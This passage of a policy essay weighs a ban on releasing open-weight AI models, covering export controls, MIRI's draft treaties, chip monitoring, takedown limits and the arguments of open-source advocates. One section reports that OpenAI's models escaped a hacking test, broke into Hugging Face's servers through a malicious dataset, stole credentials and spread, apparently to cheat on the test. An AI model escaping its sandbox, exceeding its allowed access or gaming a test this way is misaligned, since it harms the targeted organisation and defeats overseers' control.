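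Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Tech Policy Press describes the category for weights as unenforced rather than abolished.

The same administration later used export law against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the legality of doing so is doubtful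 because users receive answers and never see the weights.

Posting weights online would be a much clearer case of export, since people abroad would receive the technology itself. But export rules exempt published material. The Commerce Department can narrow that exemption, and did so in 2020 for computer files that let a machine make a gun, which can require an export licence even when they are on a public website. A similar rule for weights would in effect ban open release, because a public download page can't keep foreigners out. It would also revive Bernstein's First Amendment dispute with the government, though the government would have a better case with weights.

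### What export controls can still do

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, a government could require a licence before a company moved weights that are still private to a foreign data centre, as the 2025 rule would have done. Controls on chips apply earlier, by limiting what foreign companies can train.

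Neither measure would keep a Chinese model that is already public out of the United States. Some American officials have suggested export controls on Chinese open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. But export law mainly covers what leaves a country, and an American who downloads Kimi K3 from a Chinese website is importing it. Such controls could still stop American companies from sending the model to other countries.

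A 2019 executive order on foreign technology was designed for imports, but it might not cover model weights. It relies on an emergency powers law that does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and weights might count as such. In 2020, judges cited that limit when they blocked President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A ban on downloading foreign weights would probably need its own Act of Congress.

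## How would a ban be enforced?

A ban would be easiest to enforce before anyone trains a model, when inspectors can count chips. After a model is published, they would have to track down copies of a file. MIRI's drafts describe enforcement before training in detail but barely cover enforcement after publication, because they don't ban release. A release ban would need national laws to deal with published models.

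### Counting the chips

Under MIRI's November agreement, each member must file a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update it every 90 days. The register must give the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. Members must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

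New chips would be relatively easy to track because their production depends on a few companies. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

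Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs at least 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts and fit in two servers. To find clusters that small, MIRI would rely mainly on compulsory reporting, sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments to owners who hand over their chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,250 clusters of 16.

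Al Ramiah and colleagues would add identity checks on chip buyers and a record of each chip's owners. Regulators could seize illegal chips and fine data centres that broke the rules.

At the monitored sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent large training runs while still allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also use cameras and measure power consumption. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. For approved training runs, MIRI's technical staff could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them.

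### What 16 chips can do

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 16 of them can do about 1.58 × 10^16. At full speed, they would reach the level at which runs need approval in about a week:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The same calculation gives the times for larger clusters, which can be compared with MIRI's targets for finding them:

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's target for registering clusters of this size |
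|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2, if just over the limit |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

The detection targets closely match the time each cluster would need to reach the main cap of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would find a cluster at about the time it could finish a run of that size. But the limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, which a cluster reaches in a tenth of the time. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could break that limit several times before day 100.

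An owner of exactly 16 H100s would not have to register them. Chips rarely run at full speed, but even at 40% of full speed, these 16 would perform 10^23 FLOP in about six months. The cluster limit therefore doesn't prevent a forbidden post-training run.

Memory limits which models the owner could use. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 16 H100s could handle a model with about 80 billion weights. The owner could therefore fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B this way, but not Kimi K3. Officials would have to learn of the run from an informant or from records of the chips' sale. They might also notice if the owner published the result, but too late to prevent its release.

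Several owners could also train a model together by linking their clusters over the internet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, as MIRI's November agreement, which Barnett co-wrote, already does. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that this kind of training produces. Barnett accepts that a skilled opponent might disguise the traffic.

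### Who would stop an upload?

MIRI's drafts require members to prohibit training above the limits but specifically require penalties only for restricted research. The drafts don't require hosting sites to remove weights or cloud companies to refuse to run them. Each government would decide how to punish a company that trained an illegal model, and a company that published a model from before the agreement would face no punishment.

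A national law could give duties to three kinds of company. Developers would have to keep the weights secure, for example by limiting how much data can leave their computers. A link capped at 100 megabits per second would take about 13 hours to send even the 594-gigabyte compressed version of K3, giving a security team some time to notice. Developers are the easiest to punish, because they are few, known and often rich. A large fine might deter most of them, though Gladstone AI wanted prison to be an option.

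Hosting sites could check uploads against a list of banned files. The usual method is to calculate a short code, called a hash, from each file and compare it with the hashes of the banned ones. This finds exact copies with little computation, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method would miss every fine-tuned or compressed version. Sites could compare the weights themselves, but that takes more work and fails if the uploader has encrypted the file.

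A law could also set a deadline for removal. The EU already requires websites to take down terrorist content within an hour of an official order. A one-hour deadline would stop someone from downloading K3 at home, which takes a day and a half. But a data centre with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy all 1.56 terabytes in about 21 minutes.

Cloud companies know who their customers are and how many chips they rent, but not necessarily which models they run. Inspectors at the monitored sites MIRI proposes could help check this, but they wouldn't see a model running on someone's own small cluster.

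### Why takedown comes too late

Meta's first LLaMA model shows how little a takedown can achieve. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone anonymously posted them for download through BitTorrent, a system in which users copy pieces of a file from each other. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people kept sharing the weights because there was no single site to shut down.

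A government also couldn't confirm that everyone had deleted their copies. According to Barnett, confirming deletion is an unsolved problem even for a model that has never left its developer. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a company that had deleted everything couldn't prove it to a rival government. If a company had shared the weights with only a few people, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that they had succeeded.

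Enforcing a ban by controlling the computers that run models would require monitoring far smaller clusters than MIRI proposes, because a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run.

### An anonymous leak

Fines and prison deter people who expect to be caught, but someone who leaks weights anonymously may not expect to be caught and may not be motivated by money.

Developers can improve their odds of identifying whose copy leaked by putting a hidden mark in each copy they share. In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared online without explanation. The French company Mistral soon confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. Someone who knows about such a mark may be able to remove it, and the mark can't help a developer recover a leaked model.

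Colleagues might report a leak before it happens. MIRI's drafts protect whistleblowers and their families from dismissal, prosecution and loss of visas, void any contract that would keep them quiet, and promise them asylum. But the protection covers only reports of treaty violations and of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Publishing an older model that is good at hacking is neither, so an employee who reported a plan to leak one might have no protection. A release ban should extend the protection to people who report planned leaks of any model it covers.

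A treaty would also have to settle whether to blame the leaker's government. A reasonable treaty would be more lenient towards a government that had passed the law, inspected the developer and investigated the leak than towards one that had ignored the problem. Otherwise governments would have a reason to hide leaks. But a government could exploit this leniency by arranging a release and blaming it on an unknown employee.

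### Inspections and disputes

Under both MIRI drafts, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agrees, the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A country has to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year, and it must approve the inspectors.

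In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the fifteen-member council can order an inspection. In the November version, the United States and China must both agree, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

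MIRI expects American and Chinese intelligence agencies to make up for some of this, and both drafts forbid members to hide from each other's satellites. Inspections would work much better for chips than for weights, because it would be hard to sneak a thousand servers past the guards in 24 hours, but someone could have taken a disk of weights home months earlier.

Less serious disputes start with a question to the accused country, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what MIRI calls Protective Actions. In the November version, these decisions also need the votes of both the United States and China, so the council couldn't formally find against either one without that country's own vote, though it could still punish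 others, such as Brazil or France.

### Sabotage and force

Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Under Article XII, a member may take them against any country or group, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what would make it stop. The attacker may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

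A member can attack without asking the council, which reviews the attack only afterwards. In the November version, that review needs consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack. This is more worrying because the drafts presume that any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits is aiming for superintelligence. A company that post-trained an old model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP would fall under that presumption, even if it only wanted a better translation tool. Proportionality should rule out bombing the company, but its government would be relying on the attacker's judgement.

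Enforcing the cap by military force could start a war. If a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty ignored sanctions and trained a model above the cap, members could attack and risk nuclear retaliation, or back down and show that the threat was empty. The threat might also encourage countries to put data centres underground, where they would be harder to monitor. Something similar happened after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq went on to build a much larger nuclear weapons programme in secret. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

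The legal basis for enforcing a ban by force is also doubtful. MIRI cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is far from being one. A treaty also can't take away the rights of a country that never joined it.

MIRI replies that the threat exists whether or not a treaty mentions it, because leaders who believed a rival's project could kill everyone would act anyway. Writing it down lets countries know in advance what would provoke an attack, and lets the treaty set limits. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts that all law ultimately rests on force, but defends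 a distinction between lawful force and other violence.

There is a similar argument about a proposal for rival powers to deter each other, without a treaty, from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Analysts at the research organisation RAND called such threats "unilateral and coercive", and AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. MIRI's version is less unilateral among members because they have agreed to it, but to a non-party it would look much like the threats RAND's analysts criticised.

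The reply works only if governments share MIRI's fears. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the case for sabotage into separate claims. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that believed this might take enormous risks to prevent it. It's much harder to imagine a government risking war over an open-weight model that helps criminals break into banks. For that kind of release, sanctions are probably the most anyone would credibly threaten. Bombing the publisher after the upload wouldn't help, because copies would already be elsewhere.

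MIRI wants members to consolidate their chips in a few known places, partly because that makes the chips easier to disable. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) advises governments to spread data centres out instead, so that they are harder to attack. That year, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel made data centres a military target, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*. A government that expected a war might refuse to consolidate its chips even if it had no plans to cheat.

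### A release from outside the treaty

Even if the United States and China joined the treaty, a company in a country that hadn't joined could publish a model above the cap. Members could then punish their own citizens for hosting it, order internet providers to block the download page, and impose sanctions on the company, but none of this would remove the model from the internet.

MIRI's main answer is to keep non-parties from training such a model. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-parties could still rent chips in member states under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban rentals too. Cutting off sales would take time to work, because AI chips typically last a few years. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next-closest country would probably catch up with the United States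 and China in a couple of years. A non-party with a large stock of chips might therefore catch up before its chips wore out.

A member could also leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over or disable its large clusters. As a stronger safeguard, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. But publishing a model doesn't require a cluster, so a country that lost all its chips could still publish the models it had trained before joining.

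### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Some are political, such as governments refusing inspections or failing to deter cheating, and governments could reverse these later. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, new approaches that need much less computation, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of its weights, and the release of a model that can spread by itself.

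The definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could directly cause a catastrophe, models that could substantially help build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. A fairly harmless open-weight model could therefore qualify because of what others might turn it into. Since nobody can prove that a model has been deleted, governments could lose much of their control once a company finishes training a dangerous model, even if it never publishes the weights.

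Barnett therefore recommends preparing now, without yet stopping AI development. Governments would find out where chips are, crack down on smuggling and keep chip production in a few countries. New chips would work only if they reported their location, and developers would have to report their models' abilities. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their largest data centres are.

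No one knows where the points of no return lie, and Barnett takes this as a reason to act early. But the same reasoning would have applied to much weaker models, and it will still apply if the next ones turn out to be harmless. This seriously weakens the argument for a ban, but matters less to the argument for keeping a list of chips.

Some of the preparations would affect open-weight models even without a ban. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and giving them access through large cloud companies instead. That would keep the chips easy to locate, but a hospital that wanted to run a model on its own servers might no longer be able to buy the hardware.

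## What do open-source advocates object to?

Open-source advocates object mainly that a ban would leave the strongest AI with a few companies and take useful tools away from everyone else. Many made this case in July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Because that dispute was about US policy, some of their arguments don't apply to a treaty, and others are stronger against one.

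### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July, reviving an old argument in Washington over restricting Chinese AI. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several measures the year before. These included putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that hosted Chinese models accept liability for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left the government.

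On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied this. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped with K3.

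Two days later, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August and that Microsoft organised it. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

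The letter's signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task. They also expect open weights to increase competition, give customers more control and improve defences against hackers. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter is about American leadership and does not mention a treaty.

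The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they release it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject a prohibition, and prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is a poor answer to those risks, because people will already have copies of a model by the time a government can show that it has done harm.

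Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. His second is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He accepts that open weights may make this second danger worse, but argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

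Amodei instead proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei added that testing "would need to be global", with China taking part.

Amodei's denial rules out a ban on open-weight models "as a category", but not the kind of ban that treaty drafters have in mind, which would prohibit publishing a model that fails a test. In his reply, he does not say what should happen to such a model. In June, however, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. If that power covered publication,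 mandatory testing would amount to a conditional release ban.

In August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme's text explicitly exempts open models once they have been released. The government had not yet decided what to do about Chinese open models.

### Power in a few hands

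If businesses, schools and governments come to depend on AI, the companies that control the strongest models will be able to set prices and refuse service. A release ban would leave that control with the few companies that can afford to train such models. The letter's signatories add that an accident or break-in at one of these companies could affect everyone who relies on it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a few dominant companies could also capture their regulators and keep new competitors out.

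Amodei replied to this argument in August, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026). He argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on them. In his view, open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips, and courts and well-designed rules can restrain the largest companies more effectively.

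Amodei is partly right, since running K3 at full quality takes at least 64 chips. But many cloud companies have enough chips, so a customer who dislikes one provider can take the same model to another, which a customer of a closed model can't do. Rules could give closed-model customers some protection, but those customers would have to trust a government to enforce the rules against companies it may depend on.

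A training cap would prohibit every company from building a model stronger than the cap allows. This is the best reply to people who fear private power, but it would transfer a great deal of power to governments. Under the agreement MIRI proposed in November, two governments would decide what everyone else could train.

Scott (2026), in an essay on the news site ScheerPost, criticises both camps for not addressing who will own AI and whether the public can refuse it. People who download K3 can alter it, but they have no say in what Moonshot or Anthropic builds next.

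### The hack of Hugging Face

An incident that month illustrated the letter's argument about defence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into the company's servers through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which contained real attack commands. The safeguards on the closed models it tried first blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the stolen credentials in the records had to leave the company, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

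A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own closed models had carried out the attack. The models had escaped from a hacking test, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), they attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. A ban on open release would not have prevented the attack, but it could have taken away the model that Hugging Face used to investigate it.

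One solution is to give trusted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) recommends this kind of tiered access, with real accountability, over a choice between unrestricted models and a closed system. Tiered access would have worked for Hugging Face if the company had received approval before the attack. It would be less useful to a small business that discovers a break-in over a weekend and has never applied for access. Hugging Face also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

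Amodei doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as the main counterexample. The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can help against hackers, but it gives no reason to expect the same in biology. A capability threshold, unlike a compute threshold, could treat hacking and biology differently.

Defenders also need cheap tools. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, and that open models running locally may be the only affordable way to detect scam emails and check computer records on that scale. This is a good argument for small open models, which most limits would allow. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Even MIRI's strict cap would permit that if the developer got approval.

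Independent researchers would also lose access to the weights, which let them study how a model works inside, retrain it and repeat someone else's experiment without asking the model's developer. The sandboxes that Özcan and colleagues suggest would allow some of this work. But whoever runs the sandbox would decide who gets in, and a company might not welcome a researcher who expects to find something embarrassing.

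The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code to spot a mistake. Outside researchers can find harmful behaviour by experimenting on an open model, but they often can't tell whether it has other problems.

### Who would profit from a ban?

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, made the incumbency argument bluntly, writing that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies had approached the administration with ideas for a ban every three to five months. The report does not name the labs.

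Smaller companies could lose the most from a ban. Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 technology companies, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Even a requirement to test models could favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over far more customers.

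The usual reply is to exempt developers whose models are not very capable, as Amodei suggests. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but doubts that AI labs should set the thresholds alone. An exemption would protect most startups that build on small models, but not companies that depend on a free model nearly as good as the best closed one, because a release ban would remove that kind of model.

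Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in the most advanced AI, because competitors can offer something similar for free. Stout replies that free software such as Linux did not end investment in computing, and that companies found other things to sell. But programmers could improve Linux cheaply, whereas training a leading model is very expensive. For people who want AI to slow down, less investment would be an advantage of open weights.

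Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents out computers, so free models can increase demand for their products. James (2026) points out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. Venture capital firms also signed the letter, and many of the startups they fund need cheap models. Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly from closed models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's measures on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

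MIRI's draft treaties could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition for years, because their existing closed models would stay legal while rivals could not train new ones to match. Miotti's treaty would not give them this advantage.

### "Only outlaws will have AI"

Another objection is that the people a ban is meant to stop would ignore it. Astral Codex Ten puts it as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Honest companies would delete their copies or stop downloading new ones, while criminals would keep theirs. Stout adds that weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already all over the world, so there is no supply to cut off. A second Just Security article, which argues for tighter controls on Chinese AI, also predicts that a rushed ban would fail for this reason.

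This is a strong argument against banning K3 now, but a weaker one against banning the release of its successors. Criminals can keep copies of K3 they already have, but very few could train a leading model themselves. If every company that can train one obeyed a ban, criminals would have to steal a new model or make do with an old one. Mishcon de Reya accepts that keeping weights closed can delay the spread of capable tools, but expects them to spread eventually and advises building systems that stay secure when they do. The two approaches are compatible, since a delay would give people more time to build those systems.

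### Thresholds and harmless models

Advocates of open weights also object to rules that treat a model as dangerous because of how it was released or how much computation its training used. A hospital might need a large model to summarise patient records in several languages, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP could prohibit that model even if it would not help a terrorist. Mishcon de Reya would base regulation on capability and risk instead of openness.

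MIRI's answer is to leave small training runs alone and make exceptions for safe uses. *Article IV* of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let officials presume approval for medium-sized runs in exempt fields, which would reduce delays for developers. This works best for specialised models, such as one that reads X-rays. A general model that summarises medical notes may also be able to write malicious software, so if officials approved it for hospitals and then let its owner publish it, they would be allowing its other uses too.

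Amodei's preference for testing each capable model would ban fewer harmless ones, but it has the weaknesses of any capability threshold.

### Losing a model overnight

Users of a closed model can lose access to it for reasons that have nothing to do with them. When the government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a company that had built a product on Fable had to find another model, whereas a company that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

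Closed models also raise privacy concerns. Anthropic required customers of Fable to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admitted that this had real drawbacks. A lawyer with confidential documents might not be able to agree to that. Mishcon de Reya writes that lawyers and others use open-weight models for privileged material, for research that others must be able to reproduce, and for work that a court may need to check. Brookings adds that a car or a rescue drone may not have time to send data to a distant server and wait for an answer.

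A narrow release ban could meet some of these needs. It would forbid publishing weights but could let a developer license them to a hospital or law firm with secure computers. Miotti's ban on transfer and possession would forbid even that. Privately licensed weights can also leak, as the Miqu case showed, and customers depend on the developer to renew the licence. The letter's signatories want customers to be free of that dependence, which a release ban would prevent for the strongest models.

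### Who would accept a limit after testing?

Open-weight advocates disagree about whether a government should ever block a release. Stout opposes bans and would instead require companies to secure their own systems and watch for misuse of the models they host. The signatories of the industry's July letter oppose prohibition but don't explain what they would do about a model that clearly helped people make biological weapons. Just Security quotes the letter as asking for "proportionate safeguards", but neither version of the letter contains that phrase.

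Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, is more specific. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, a widely used open-source system for running websites, and is "firmly in the open-weights camp". Buytaert would normally allow publication and give duties to everyone who controls part of the process, including the developer, the hosting site and the company that connects the model to other tools. A government could block a release only with clear evidence on two points:

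1. The model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do.
2. Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of moving the release to another country.

The first condition is a test of marginal risk, which runs into problems when many developers publish similar models. A treaty that also binds China could meet the second condition more easily than an American ban could, so an advocate who opposes a national ban on these grounds could consistently support an international one. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was dangerous enough, but thought one eventually would be.

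| Who | Could a government block a release? | Preferred approach |
|---|---|---|
| Stout | No | Better security at AI companies and monitoring of hosted models |
| Signatories of the July letter | They oppose prohibition and "premature" restrictions | Protections tied to demonstrated harms |
| Buytaert | Rarely, if both conditions are met | Duties for each person or company with control |
| Just Security | It could keep a model that fails tests off the US market | The same tests for all models, ideally by a neutral international agency |
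| Amodei | Apparently, if a model fails a mandatory test | Worldwide testing of capable models, open or closed |

### Objections to a binding treaty

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) object to binding international limits of any kind. They argue that such agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which would use American restraint to catch up or move ahead. Nuclear inspectors could watch for scarce, bulky materials, but AI inspectors would probably need access to models, data and code, which competing countries would be reluctant to give them.

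A compute threshold avoids only part of this problem. Inspectors can count chips without seeing the weights, but MIRI's November agreement also gives American and Chinese inspectors access to the training data and code of medium-sized runs. The objection is stronger against a capability threshold, which requires someone to test the model itself. McBride and Thierer are right that a country might cheat, but their alternative, staying ahead of China, does little about misuse of open-weight models when the strongest ones are already Chinese.

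Advocates of open weights have also criticised a newer plan for a deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, proposed in July 2026 to slow AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would ban any further advanced open-weight models. The blogger 1a3orn, whom the plan's authors call a constructive critic in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, set out several objections in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*

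The most relevant objection concerns privacy, because the plan would let governments physically read most of what passes through AI computers. Consumers would be guaranteed that nobody stored their requests if those requests ran on a set of machines with a combined capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Another 100 million H100-equivalents would have weaker protection, and up to 100 billion would have none, so the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. Because advanced open-weight models would be banned, people could not avoid the monitoring by running an equally good model at home. 1a3orn compares this to giving the government access to every file on a person's computer.

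1a3orn also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes about which research to allow. In one of the plan's examples, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. MIRI's drafts handle this better by specifying who votes and who has a veto. They would also leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, so people could still run many existing models in private.

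One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The author also said the plan "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. MIRI's Scher, who worries that people would use open-weight models for banned research, would probably disagree, at least about a long halt.

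## Would governments that promote open models agree?

The governments whose signatures matter most would probably refuse a low training cap today. China and the United States support open-weight models in their official plans, and many smaller countries build national models on weights that others have published. A narrower treaty that forbids publishing only those models that fail an agreed test has a better chance. China has drafted export rules that it could adapt for this purpose, and the EU can already require a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the EU market.

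### Why China supports open models

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for international open-source communities and lower barriers to using AI. But it supports the free flow of only non-sensitive technology, which leaves Beijing to decide what is sensitive. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later, President Xi Jinping told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech.

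Open release helps China cope with its shortage of advanced chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that some leading Chinese founders think this shortage puts the country about two years behind the United States. Popular open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

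*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, lists prestige and a wish to undercut American labs' revenue among China's motives for releasing open models. China would lose most of these advantages under a ban on open release, whereas the leading American labs already keep their best models closed.

### Signs of a shift in Beijing

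In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank.

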